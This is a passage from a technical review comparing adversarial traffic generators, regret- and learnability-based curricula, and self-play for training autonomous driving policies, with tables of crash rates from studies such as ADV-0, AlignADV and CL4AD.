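| Heuristic | 69.6% | 24.9 | 74.7% |

ADV-0 is a somewhat stronger attacker than CAT, but most of its strength comes from how it selects paths rather than from the learning step. Paths chosen by the original network's own probabilities caused collisions in 12.5% of scenes. Picking the candidate with the lowest estimated return raised this to 36.3%, about the same as CAT's figure, and updating the generator added another 4.4 percentage points. The update also changed the kind of attack, raising the share of paths in the rarest groups from 14% to 25%, as one would expect if the policy's failures had moved to unusual traffic.

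Collision rates like these are comparable only within one study. CAT produced collisions with a trained policy in 69% of scenes in its original evaluation but in 30% in the SAGE experiments, because the policies and test procedures differed.

A separate experiment with the learning algorithm TD3 tested whether the generator has to keep changing. One version of ADV-0 prepared its preference pairs once, against the untrained policy, and then kept the resulting generator fixed. The generator's training budget was unchanged. The average crash rate over five kinds of test traffic was 37.8%, worse than the 34.4% for training on log replay alone. Selecting attacks from the original network without any updates gave 31.4%, and the full method gave 25.5%. A generator fitted to the untrained policy's mistakes therefore seems to provide poor training once the policy improves.

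However, TD3 gains the most from updating the generator. Averaged over six algorithms, updating it lowered the crash rate only from 25.8% to 24.0%, so the case for aiming traffic at the current policy is stronger than the case for also retraining the generator.

### Why the most dangerous attacker is a poor teacher

The heuristic attacker causes far more collisions than any learned method, but collision count alone does not make an attacker useful for training. A policy learns by comparing the results of different actions. If the attacking car hits the ego vehicle whatever the ego vehicle does, braking and swerving earn about the same return, and the policy cannot learn from the episode which to choose. Simulation time spent on these unavoidable crashes is therefore wasted.

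Training on severe attacks can also make a policy too cautious. A car that crawls gives others less chance to hit it, so crawling becomes a good strategy if nearly every episode contains an attack. In the CAT experiments, the policy trained on rule-based attacks crashed less in log replay than one trained without attacks (15.6% against 19.9%), but it completed only 62% of its routes instead of 73%. Nie and colleagues found that their policy trained on rule-based attacks drove about a third slower than the one trained on log replay. Both attack-trained policies resemble the very slow policy C in the two-scenario world.

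A third objection is that the heuristic attacker moves in ways real cars can't. Nie and colleagues score a path with two penalties. The kinematic penalty grows when braking or acceleration exceeds 7 metres per second squared, sideways acceleration exceeds 6, or the car turns faster than 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees) per second. The behavioural penalty grows when the car turns more than 180 degrees in total, or turns while hardly moving. Against a trained policy, the heuristic attacker had a kinematic penalty of 114, compared with 3.0 for CAT and 2.5 for SAGE at full strength. CAT had the highest behavioural penalty, at 8.2, compared with 2.2 for the heuristic attacker and 1.5 for SAGE.

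ADV-0 uses this measure to argue that its attacks remain plausible. Random draws from its generator had a penalty of 9.8. Selecting by estimated return raised it to 11.4, and selecting only for collisions raised it to 12.0. Selection therefore makes the paths only slightly rougher.

The realism penalty is narrow because it depends only on the attacking car's own movement and ignores the road, the other vehicles and what a driver might want. A car that drifts smoothly into oncoming traffic at constant speed gets a good score. The penalty also doesn't measure how often such movements occur, and *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports that ADV-0's paths are less probable under the traffic prior than CAT's, as the method intends. "Plausible" here therefore means only that a car could physically follow the path, and finding out whether drivers ever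 do would require traffic data.

### Fine-tuning two planners

The policies in the experiments so far steer and brake directly. ADV-0 can also fine-tune planners, which output a path for a separate controller to follow. PlanTF proposes several paths and scores them, while SMART builds a path one short movement at a time, much as a language model builds a sentence. Before fine-tuning, both had learned by imitating recorded drivers. Both planned a new path once a second.

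In each adversarial scene, the planner proposes a group of paths, and a formula rates the next two seconds of each. The formula rewards progress and penalises collisions, leaving the road, harsh movements and speeds far from 10 metres per second. The update then makes paths with above-average ratings more probable. Rating the paths directly is simpler than waiting for the outcome of the drive, because that outcome also depends on the controller's behaviour, which makes the effect of the plan harder to isolate.

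| Planner | Crashes before | Crashes after | Relative change | Change in log replay only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 35.7% | 26.3% | −26% | −10% |
| SMART | 39.6% | 30.5% | −23% | −10% |

The first three numeric columns are averages over log replay and four kinds of adversarial traffic. Most of the improvement comes from the adversarial tests. In log replay, PlanTF's crash rate fell only from 22.0% to 19.9%. Both planners also completed more of their routes but kept less closely to the target speed.

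The experiment compares each planner before and after fine-tuning, but it includes no version fine-tuned on ordinary traffic with the same formula. Planners trained only to imitate people have never been penalised for a collision, so some of the gain may come from the formula rather than the adversary. The results show that ADV-0 works with planners of quite different designs, but they don't show how much the adversary itself contributes.

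### Which distribution each policy trained on

All four methods take scenes from Waymo recordings and change the path of one attacking car. What the policy becomes robust to therefore depends on how each method selects that path.

| Method | The attacking car's path in a given scene |
|---|---|
| CAT | The highest-scoring of 32 draws from the original DenseTNT |
| SAGE | The highest-ranked draw from a mix of two fine-tuned copies, increasingly aggressive as training goes on |
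| Adv-BMT | A backward prediction from a randomly chosen collision, if it passes the rules |
| ADV-0 | One of 32 draws from the updated generator, chosen with probability proportional to $e^{-\hat J/\tau}$ |

With Adv-BMT, the ranges its designers set for the time, angle and speed of impact determine how common each type of crash is. The traffic data affect only how the car reaches the point of impact. The other methods keep some connection to traffic frequencies through DenseTNT, but selecting the worst of 32 draws removes much of that connection.

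ADV-0's distribution is also harsher than its formula for the ideal attacker implies. The formula reweights the traffic prior once, by $e^{-J/\tau}$. In the training loop, the generator learns to imitate that reweighted distribution, and the softmax then reweights the generator's samples again. With a perfectly trained generator, exact estimates, the same temperature in both steps and many candidates, the result would be proportional to $G_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-2J/\tau}$, which is the ideal attacker at half the temperature. In practice the generator matches its target imperfectly and the softmax chooses from only 32 paths, so the actual distribution has no simple formula.

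These methods train the policy against one distribution at a time, not against every distribution in a ball. Each distribution depends on what the policy can do at that point in training, so two policies trained with the same method face different traffic. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* does derive a lower bound on the return in real traffic, assuming the traffic prior closely matches real traffic.

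The adversary in these methods also cannot choose which scene comes up, only the path within it, whereas an adversary with a KL budget over whole scenarios could make dangerous junctions more common. These methods also don't let the adversary add a second attacker or use a pedestrian or cyclist, so a policy can do well against all four without ever encountering a child running into the road.

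## Training on scenarios the policy can solve and learn from

Crashes that no driver could avoid waste training time and make policies harder to compare. For example, the two-scenario world could have a third scenario in which a lorry breaks through the central barrier of a motorway right in front of the ego vehicle. This scenario never occurs under the reference, and every policy has a loss of 1 in it. The worst-case losses of policies A, B and C would then rise from 0.5, 0.1 and 0.09 to 1, so they could no longer be used to rank the policies.

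Limiting the adversary doesn't help. If it may move 0.05 of probability, it now moves all 0.05 from ordinary following to the lorry and leaves cut-ins at 2%. The average losses become 0.06 for A, 0.0706 for B and 0.1355 for C. A again has the lowest loss, as it did with no adversary, although B was best when the adversary could shift probability only to cut-ins. The lorry crash adds nearly the same amount to every policy's loss, so shifting probability to it doesn't penalise A further for handling cut-ins badly.

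### Regret

One remedy is to count only the loss that a better policy would have avoided. The regret of a policy in a scenario is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,z)=\ell(\pi,z)-\min_{\pi'}\ell(\pi',z),$$

and minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

| Policy | Regret in ordinary following | Regret in cut-in | Regret with the lorry | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
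| B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | **0.02** |
| C | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

B wins with or without the lorry, because an adversary that seeks regret gains nothing from a crash that nobody can avoid.

An obvious objection to using regret is that it depends on the best possible policy, which is usually unknown. Suppose an engineer discovers a policy D that has no loss in cut-ins but a loss of 0.8 in ordinary following. Nobody would put D on the road, but it reduces the lowest known loss in a cut-in from 0.09 to 0, which raises B's largest regret to 0.1 and leaves C's at 0.09. The minimax-regret choice therefore changes from B to the very slow policy C because of a policy that is worse than both. An engineer who hasn't found D can't know that it exists.

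Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimate regret by training a second policy. They worked with mazes, where an adversary rewarded for the learner's failures can simply wall off the goal. Their method, PAIRED, rewards it differently:

1. An adversary network builds a maze.
2. The policy in training and a second policy, the antagonist, each attempt it several times.
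3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the policy's average return.
4. Training rewards the adversary and the antagonist for a high estimate, and the policy for a low one.

The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, because the antagonist fails too. But the regret estimate is accurate only if the antagonist performs well. If both policies crash in a scenario that a good driver would survive, the estimated regret is zero and the crash looks unavoidable.

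Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimax regret gives a guarantee that worst-case training lacks. Suppose every outcome is either a success or a failure, returns vary less within each class than the gap between the two, and some policy succeeds in every scenario where success is possible. Then any policy that minimises maximum regret also succeeds in all of those scenarios. This is because failing in a solvable scenario gives a regret at least as large as the gap, while the policy that succeeds wherever possible never has a regret that large.

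In driving, it is a strong assumption that one policy can succeed in every solvable scenario. Suppose an oncoming vehicle has lost control and will slide left or right, and the ego vehicle must swerve before it can tell which. Each version is solvable by a policy that happens to swerve the correct way, but no policy solves both. Swerving each way half the time minimises the worst-case regret, which is then 0.5 in both versions.

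Such scenarios can also stop the policy from learning. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that once a policy has reached the lowest achievable bound on its regret, the adversary generates only scenarios in which regret can't fall. Here it would keep producing sliding vehicles and never a cut-in with a regret of 0.3, which the policy could still learn to handle. Their refined objective keeps the bound and continues to improve the policy in other scenarios.

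### Learnability

Learnability needs no best policy, because it depends only on how the current one performs. If $p$ is the probability that the current policy succeeds in a scenario, the learnability of the scenario is

$$p(1-p).$$

A scenario's learnability is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy succeeds. It is zero if the policy always succeeds or always fails, and highest, at 0.25, when the policy succeeds half the time. Two runs of the same scenario end differently with probability $2p(1-p)$, twice the learnability. The main argument for this measure is that policies which learn by comparing outcomes need runs that end differently.

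With failure as the loss, regret and learnability compare as follows:

| Scenario | Current success rate | Best possible success rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in the policy has mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut-in the policy has half learned | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Solvable cut-in it has never survived | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unavoidable crash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crash that depends on another driver's whim | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

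Learnability can't distinguish a hard but solvable cut-in from an unavoidable crash. It also gives its top score to a crash that depends purely on luck, even though the policy can't learn anything from it. Its practical advantage is that anyone who can run the policy can estimate $p$.

### AlignADV: attacks that an expert can survive

AlignADV, which Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, introduced in June 2026, keeps the adversary but restricts it to solvable scenarios. The attacker still lowers the policy's return $J$, subject to the constraint

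$$\max_{\pi'} J(\pi',z)\ge\delta,$$

which means that at least one policy could drive through the scenario with a return of $\delta$ or more. Nobody can check every policy, so a single rule-based expert stands in for all of them. The expert knows exactly where every other vehicle will go. It brakes hard if it foresees a collision from the front or side, and accelerates if a vehicle is about to hit it from behind and the road ahead is clear. A scenario counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route.

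This test can be wrong in both directions. A driver who knows the future can escape situations that a driver relying on sensors could not. But the expert steers only to follow its lane, so it fails in scenarios where swerving would have worked.

The generator is DenseTNT, as in CAT and ADV-0. It proposes 32 paths for the attacking car, and the expert drives against each one. Mei and colleagues then pair a path that the expert survived with one that it didn't, and fine-tune the generator by direct preference optimisation to make the survivable path more probable. If the expert fails against all 32, the preferred path in a pair is the one that lets it get further. Scenes in which the expert survives all 32 contribute no pairs.

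Fine-tuning reduced the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20, or from about 4% to 0.1%. The attacks remained about as dangerous, with an average shortest time to collision of 0.58 seconds before and after. The original 4% matters because it is more than one path in every 32, and an attacker that always picks the most dangerous candidate probably picks an unsolvable one far more than 4% of the time.

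#### Predicting where the policy will fail

AlignADV also chooses which scenarios to train on, using a network that predicts the current policy's chance of success without running a simulation. One input is a "behavioural fingerprint", the policy's steering and acceleration in 149 standard situations. The network also takes 20 moments from an earlier policy's run in the same scenario, the current policy's actions at those moments, and estimates of how well those actions will turn out.

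The predictor is right a modest 73% of the time, but it does better on its most confident predictions. Of the tenth of cases it rated most likely to fail, 88.5% did fail, compared with 79.6% for the best simple rule. Removing the fingerprint lowered the 88.5% only to 87.4% and hardly changed the overall accuracy, so the fingerprint seems not to be essential, although Mei and colleagues say it is.

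Every 25,000 steps, AlignADV weights each scenario by $1-\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the predicted chance of success, rather than by learnability, $p(1-p)$. For three scenarios with success rates of 5%, 50% and 95%, weighting by $1-\hat p$ gives them 63%, 33% and 3% of the training, while weighting by learnability gives them 14%, 72% and 14%. AlignADV therefore concentrates on scenarios in which the policy nearly always fails. Unsolvable scenarios would get the highest weight, so the method relies on the expert having removed them.

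#### Results

Mei and colleagues trained policies on 382 Waymo scenes and tested them on 98 others.

| Training | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Steps to bring crashes in recorded traffic below 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 18.7% | 40.3% | Not within 1,000,000 |
| CAT | 15.95% | 35.8% | 950,000 |
| Solvable attacks, chosen at random | 14.8% | 33.3% | 693,000 |
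| Solvable attacks, chosen by the predictor | 11.8% | 31.4% | 564,000 |

The full method reached the 16% threshold in 40.6% fewer steps than CAT. That figure somewhat overstates the advantage, because CAT finished at 15.95% and so barely passed the threshold, near the end of training. In adversarial traffic, with a threshold of 36%, the full method needed 31% fewer steps. Both figures exclude the simulation needed to prepare the preference pairs and the predictor.

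The final crash rates are better evidence. Removing unsolvable attacks lowered the rate in recorded traffic by 1.2 percentage points, which is well within the variation between training runs. Choosing scenarios with the predictor lowered it by another 3.0 points. Choosing them by a fixed difficulty score or by the policy's past results gave crash rates of 14.7% and 14.9%, no better than choosing at random. Most of the benefit in recorded traffic therefore came from the predictor's up-to-date estimate of what the policy could do. In adversarial traffic, removing unsolvable attacks and using the predictor contributed about equally.

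### CL4AD: choosing among 80,000 recorded scenes

AlignADV chose from a few hundred scenes. Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, tested whether choosing scenes carefully still helps when scenes are plentiful and simulation takes little compute. They used GPUDrive, a simulator that runs hundreds of Waymo scenes at once on a graphics processor, with one policy driving all the controlled vehicles. Their method, CL4AD (August 2026), chooses only from existing scenes. It scores each scene after running it, ranks the scenes by score, and draws a scene of rank $k$ with probability proportional to $k^{-1/\beta}$, plus a bonus for scenes it hasn't used for a while.

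The score can be learnability, with $p$ as the share of vehicles in the scene that reach their goals. This differs a little from the definition above, because if five vehicles always succeed and five always fail, $p$ is 0.5 even though no outcome varies. The score can also be an estimate of regret, and the most reliable version uses the highest return so far in that scene in place of the unknown best return. A scene that the policy has never solved may then appear to have little regret, as with PAIRED.

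With 1,000 training scenes, CL4AD reached 99% success in unseen scenes a billion steps earlier than uniform sampling and in 77% less time. Scoring and ranking took about 1% of the computing time. For learnability, Koprulu and colleagues changed the distribution only mildly, setting $\beta$ to 4, which makes the top-ranked of 1,000 scenes 5.6 times as likely to be sampled as the last. Lower values, common in earlier work, concentrated training on too few scenes.

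The 99% measures learning speed, not safety. GPUDrive places each vehicle's goal where its recording ends, and the public test scenes contain only about one second of recorded movement, so the goals are about a second's drive away. A vehicle can also collide on the way and still count as successful, because a collision doesn't end the run.

CL4AD kept its advantage over uniform sampling with more data. With 10,000 scenes, its best versions needed over 55% fewer steps to reach 99%, and with 80,000 scenes the learnability version needed 72% fewer. But at 80,000, one simpler rule, preferring scenes with many vehicles, matched CL4AD. That rule had given no advantage with fewer scenes, so it's hard to say whether the tie reflects something general about large collections.

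### Self-play without an adversary

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, argue for training without adversaries or rankings. In their simulator, GIGAFLOW, copies of a single policy drive all the vehicles, and the policy is trained with a simple reward and no human driving data. The simulator runs 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors, and training covered 1.6 billion kilometres. The resulting policy achieved the best results to date on three benchmarks and averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation.

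Self-play produces difficult traffic without anyone designing it, because the vehicles' routes to their destinations conflict. When the policy improves, all the vehicles drive differently, which creates new conflicts. Koprulu and colleagues saw this in GPUDrive, where progress by some vehicles kept making a scene harder for others. Since no vehicle is rewarded for crashing, unavoidable crashes, which are a problem in adversarial training, are presumably rare.

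The scale and variety of training scenarios seem to matter a great deal. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained by plain self-play on 10 maps caused a collision in 42.8% of tests among Intelligent Driver Model cars. The rate fell to 5.8% with 1,000 maps and 3.8% with 50,000. Adding thirty minutes of human driving data helped when maps were scarce, lowering the rate with 100 maps from 28.9% to 16.8%.

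Other groups have had less success. In *DriveZero*, letting the policy also drive up to ten of the surrounding vehicles gave no consistent advantage over training a single car. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained on a map of Tartu, in Estonia, that fell short of GIGAFLOW's results. They ignored stop signs, exploited loopholes in the reward at traffic lights, and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. The last fault is to be expected from self-play, because a policy trained only with copies of itself learns that others will make room. Policies trained under constant attack tend instead to be too cautious and drive very slowly. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to using self-play policies on real roads.

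### Searching over training distributions

Regret, learnability and predicted failure are all guesses at what will improve a policy. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lamarck's Driving School*, instead try out whole training distributions and keep those that produce the best drivers. Their search, published in October 2026, describes a distribution by features such as traffic density, starting speed, road layout and the typical time to collision. It runs for 12 generations of 10 candidates:

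1. Each candidate consists of a distribution and a policy inherited from the previous generation.
2. The policy trains on its distribution for 25,000 steps.
3. A fixed set of 100 evaluation scenes gives the policy a score.
4. The best candidates become parents. Their distributions mix and mutate, and their trained policies pass to the next generation.

The name comes from this last step, since Lamarck believed that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired. A feasibility check rejects distributions that violate physical limits or make the driving task impossible.

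The search takes 3 million training steps, so Ye and colleagues averaged the successful distributions into a fixed six-stage schedule that anyone can reuse in 300,000 steps. The schedule starts with dense traffic, moves to smooth and well-spaced traffic, then to fast and crowded roads, and ends with slow, calm driving, so it doesn't run from easy to hard.

| Training | Overall score | Collisions, Waymo | Collisions, nuScenes | Left the road, nuScenes |
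|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 78.6 | 18.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| Easy-to-hard curriculum | 79.8 | 15.2% | 22.9% | 9.2% |
| CAT | 80.1 | 16.2% | 20.0% | 10.6% |
| Six-stage schedule | **82.7** | **13.2%** | 21.9% | **5.3%** |

The schedule had the best overall score, averaged over five runs, but on nuScenes the gain came from staying on the road, not from avoiding collisions. The comparison also favours the schedule, because half of the evaluation scenes that guided the search came from nuScenes, a dataset the other methods never used. The schedule comes from a single search, so another search might produce different stages.

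Researchers who use the search still have to choose a distribution, but they choose it for the evaluation scenes instead of the training scenes. The "best" result is the one that scores highest on those 100 evaluation scenes, using the weights that Ye and colleagues gave to successes, collisions and leaving the road.

### Who decides that a crash was unavoidable

Every method that sets aside unavoidable crashes needs a standard for what a driver could have done. AlignADV uses an expert who knows the future, and PAIRED uses another network in training. Regulators have chosen a careful human driver as the standard in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems that take over driving within a lane. The regulation came into force on 22 January 2021, according to its Spanish edition, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 157 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021). For situations that the rules don't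 spell out, the English text reproduced by Lexploria requires safety "at least to the level at which a competent and careful human driver" could minimise the risks.

The regulation represents this driver as a computer model. A tester simulates a scenario with the model in control, and if the model crashes, the scenario counts as unpreventable. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes the regulation's two models. The Japanese model is built around a fixed reaction time, while the Fuzzy Safety Model brakes gradually as the risk rises.

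Such a standard can class a crash as unpreventable even when an automated car could avoid it. The Fuzzy Safety Model reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second when a car travelling at 10 cuts in. The gap shrinks by 7.5 metres before the model reacts and by 8.3 metres while it brakes, so the model needs a gap of 15.8 metres (ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force). An automated car that reacted instantly would need only 8.3 metres, so it could avoid a crash after a cut-in at 12 metres, which the standard counts as unpreventable. A developer who trains only on "preventable" scenarios therefore gives up part of the advantage of automation.

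Whether a scenario can be solved also depends on when it starts. A crash that nobody could avoid one second before impact may have been easy to avoid five seconds before, by slowing down or keeping a longer gap. If the scenario starts too late, the crash is treated as unavoidable, even though the policy's own driving might have caused it.

In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) apply the regulation's standard to generated crashes. Their generator, CARS, picks the surrounding vehicle that poses the greatest threat, switches to another if the threat changes, and uses a diffusion model to steer this attacker towards the ego vehicle. After a crash, they replay the scene with the attacker's path unchanged and a reference driver controlling the ego vehicle's speed. The crash is attributable to the policy if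 the reference driver avoids it.

Of the 408 crashes that CARS produced from nuScenes scenes, 88.7% were attributable according to the Fuzzy Safety Model. The share was 7.3% for STRIVE, 21.1% for a rule-based attacker modelled on CAT, and 44.8% for SafeSim, though SafeSim's figure is based on only 29 crashes. The training reward for CARS doesn't include the reference driver, but it favours a sustained approach over a sudden lunge, which evidently gives a careful driver time to brake.

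The verdict depends on the choice of reference driver. The Japanese model avoided 79.7% of the same crashes, and a third model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, avoided 97.1%. Of these crashes, 73.8% were avoided by all three models and 97.8% by at least one. The models therefore disagree on 24% of the crashes, and whether the policy is to blame for those depends on which model is used. This supports O'Kelly and colleagues' complaint that rules for assigning blame are subjective, although most of the verdicts don't change. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) finds that the verdict also depends on how the tester parameterises the scenarios.

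If a reference driver that only brakes avoids a crash, the crash was avoidable, so Xiao and colleagues can present 88.7% as a lower bound on the share of avoidable crashes. If the reference driver crashes, a swerve might still have worked. At German roundabouts, where vehicles approach from the side, the attributable share fell to 57.5%, and part of that drop may be because the reference driver can't swerve.

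### What can still be guaranteed

Suppose a certificate bounds the average loss by $c$ over the scenarios that remain after exclusions. If losses never exceed 1 and excluded scenarios make up a share $\alpha$ of real traffic, the overall average loss is at most

$$(1-\alpha)\,c+\alpha.$$

If the certified crash rate is 1 in a million and excluded scenarios occur with probability $\alpha$ of 3 in a million, the bound is about 4 in a million. The exclusions can account for most of the bound, and $\alpha$ can only come from traffic data. The bound stays valid if an avoidable crash is wrongly labelled unavoidable, because it already counts every excluded scenario as a crash. But a crash rate quoted without $\alpha$ would completely hide the mistake.

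Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that a policy within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable return under every distribution over the same scenarios. They assume that the policy can see which scenario it is in, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\epsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\epsilon$ in each scenario, so its average regret is also at most $\epsilon$ under any distribution. This guarantee requires no choice of radius and no exclusions. In the three-scenario world, policy B's average loss is within 0.02 of the best possible under any distribution. With the lorry at 5% and cut-ins at 2%, for example, B's average loss is 0.0706 and the best possible is 0.0518.

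Such a bound limits avoidable harm, not total harm. If runaway lorries were common, B would crash often and still have a tiny regret. When the policy can't see which scenario it faces, the guarantee also weakens by the regret that no single policy can avoid, which is 0.5 for the sliding vehicle. The theorem applies only to policies whose worst-case regret is low. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' own experiments in simple grid worlds, methods that train on estimated regret did better than uniform sampling but did not always find such a policy.

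Removing unavoidable crashes from training can also remove scenarios the policy could learn from, depending on the loss. If the loss is a crash indicator, every policy scores 1 against the lorry, so there is nothing to learn. But if the loss rises with impact speed, a policy that brakes before the collision does better than one that doesn't, and regret includes the difference. A filter that discards the scenario because the expert crashed would then prevent the policy from learning to brake in it.

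## Whether robustness to one generator carries over to others

A policy that does well against the generator it trained with may be safer in general, or it may only have learned to recognise that generator's attacks. Researchers can check this with a cross-test by training policies on several kinds of traffic and testing every policy on every kind. If what the policies learn is specific to a generator, each should outperform the others in the traffic it trained on but not elsewhere.

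### Five kinds of traffic in ADV-0's cross-test

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* compares five training methods: the full ADV-0 method, ADV-0 without preference learning (so the generator never changes), CAT, heuristic attacks and log replay. For each method, six reinforcement-learning algorithms trained policies on 400 Waymo scenes, with five random seeds per algorithm. The table shows average crash rates in 100 other scenes, with one column for each kind of test traffic.

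| Training | Log replay | ADV-0 | CAT | SAGE | Heuristic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% | **24.0%** |
| ADV-0 without preference learning | 16.7% | 31.7% | 29.9% | 27.0% | 23.9% | 25.8% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 27.9% |
| Heuristic attacks | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| Log replay | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% | 32.0% |

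ADV-0 training gives the lowest crash rate in every column. Its average lead over CAT ranges from 2.6 to 5.5 percentage points across the six algorithms. The ADV-0 policies also completed more of their routes (71%, against 68% for CAT and 64% for log replay), so timid driving doesn't explain their lower crash rate. ADV-0's lead over the version without preference learning comes largely from TD3 and averages only one point across the other five algorithms.

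These results show no sign that policies do best in the kind of traffic they were trained in. The CAT-trained policies crashed more often in CAT traffic than either group of ADV-0 policies, and slightly more often than the policies trained on heuristic attacks. The policies trained on heuristic attacks came fourth out of five in heuristic traffic. Compared with training on log replay, ADV-0 training lowered the crash rate by 23% in ADV-0 traffic and by 22% to 30% in the other three kinds of adversarial traffic.

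Training with ADV-0 also lowered the crash rate by 24% in log replay, which has no attacker. If the proportional gain is the same with and without an attacker, the simplest explanation is that adversarial training made these policies drive better in general. That is useful, but it differs from protection against rare and dangerous behaviour. The policies had room for general improvement, since even the ADV-0 group crashed in 16% of unmodified logs. That group averaged 0.48 safety violations per run on those logs, three times its crash rate, so most violations were not collisions. Presumably the car left the road in those cases.

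### How different the test generators are

The five training methods rank in the same order in every column, except that CAT and heuristic attacks swap places twice, by 0.2 points or less. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the five tests were independent, because they share their 100 scenes and their simulator. Each of the four adversarial tests also changes only one car's path, and all but the heuristic one start from DenseTNT.

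ADV-0 and CAT overlap even more. The returns in the cross-test's ADV-0 column match those listed elsewhere for the generator without preference learning, so the test traffic seems to come from the original DenseTNT network, which CAT also uses. If so, the two generators differ only in how they choose among the 32 candidate paths, and we should expect a policy that copes with one to cope with the other.

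In a separate comparison against an updated generator, policies trained with preference learning earned an average return 4.5 points higher than policies trained without it. Against the original generator, the advantage was 3.6 points, so about four fifths of the gain carried over. This is encouraging, but it tests transfer only between two very similar generators.

### Why SAGE's cross-test seems to disagree

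Nie and colleagues warn that policies tend to do best against the generator they trained with, a pattern missing from ADV-0's results. In Nie and colleagues' cross-test, the CAT-trained policy had the lowest crash rate in CAT traffic, and the same was true of the policies trained on rule-based attacks and SAGE in traffic from their own generators.

The two studies differ in several ways that matter here. Nie and colleagues used only TD3, with 300 training scenes and 70 test scenes. They had also removed scenes in which the attacking car's recorded path was very short or already crossed the map's boundaries. Above all, the studies compare different sets of policies. SAGE's test includes no ADV-0 policy, and ADV-0's test includes no SAGE-trained policy, because SAGE adds its own gradual increase in difficulty. The fairest comparison uses the TD3 results from both. These are the crash rates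 in CAT traffic:

| Training | SAGE's test, TD3 | ADV-0's test, TD3 | ADV-0's test, six algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 30.7% | – | – |
| ADV-0 | – | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| CAT | 29.8% | 34.3% | 31.3% |
| Rule-based (heuristic) attacks | 34.8% | 32.0% | 31.1% |
| Log replay | 45.4% | 45.5% | 36.8% |

Most of the disagreement between the two studies comes from which methods they compared. CAT was the best of four methods in SAGE's test, but ADV-0 was not among them, so that result is consistent with CAT losing to ADV-0 in the other study. The policies trained on log replay crashed at almost exactly the same rate in both studies, which suggests that the two versions of CAT traffic were about equally hard.

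CAT-trained policies beat policies trained on rule-based attacks by 5.0 points in one study (three or four of 70 test scenes) and lost to them by 2.3 points in the other (about two of 100). Their lead over SAGE-trained policies in CAT traffic is less than one scene. Chance differences between scenes and training runs could easily produce gaps this small, so neither study settles whether CAT-trained policies have an advantage in CAT traffic.

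In rule-based traffic, the two studies differ too much for that explanation. Nie and colleagues report crash rates of 29.3% for the policy trained on rule-based attacks and 38.9% for the CAT-trained policy. In ADV-0's TD3 results, the CAT-trained policy crashed less often, at 23.7% against 30.5%. The policy trained on log replay crashed in 46.1% of scenes in Nie and colleagues' study and 28.0% in ADV-0's, although both studies took the rule-based attacker from the CAT experiments.

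The heuristic attacks in ADV-0's cross-test were probably milder than those in its direct test of the attackers. In the direct test, the heuristic attacker hit a PPO policy trained on log replay in 70% of scenes, but in the cross-test, PPO policies trained the same way crashed in only 38% of scenes with heuristic traffic. The two figures should be close, as they are for CAT (37% and 38%). The heuristic attacker is the only one of the four that doesn't rely on DenseTNT, so it should be the most informative test of transfer, but its results are the hardest to trust.

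### New scenes and stronger attacks

Even with a single generator, a policy may learn the particular scenes instead of a general skill. Guo, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Evaluation as Evolution* (April 2026) with a method called E2. E2 looks for the few cars whose movements are most entangled with the ego vehicle's, and a small language model then rules out those that couldn't plausibly interfere, such as parked cars. A diffusion model generates traffic for the whole scene while a steering term pushes the chosen cars towards a collision. A setting $\eta$ controls the strength of the push.

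Guo and colleagues used the resulting scenarios to fine-tune a planner that follows the lanes on a map. They compared it with the original planner in the nuScenes scenes used for tuning and in held-out ones. Failures in the tuning scenes fell by 100% at the matched strength, $\eta=1$, and by 43% at double that strength. In the held-out scenes, the reductions at the two strengths ranged from 30% to 37.5%.

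At the matched strength, well over half of the improvement was specific to the tuning scenes, partly because Guo and colleagues also chose the method's settings on those scenes. At the higher strength, the gains in familiar and unfamiliar scenes were much closer. A reduction of about a third seems to carry over to unfamiliar scenes, though the percentages appear to come from small counts. For example, a drop from eight failures to five is 37.5%, and a drop from ten to seven is 30%.

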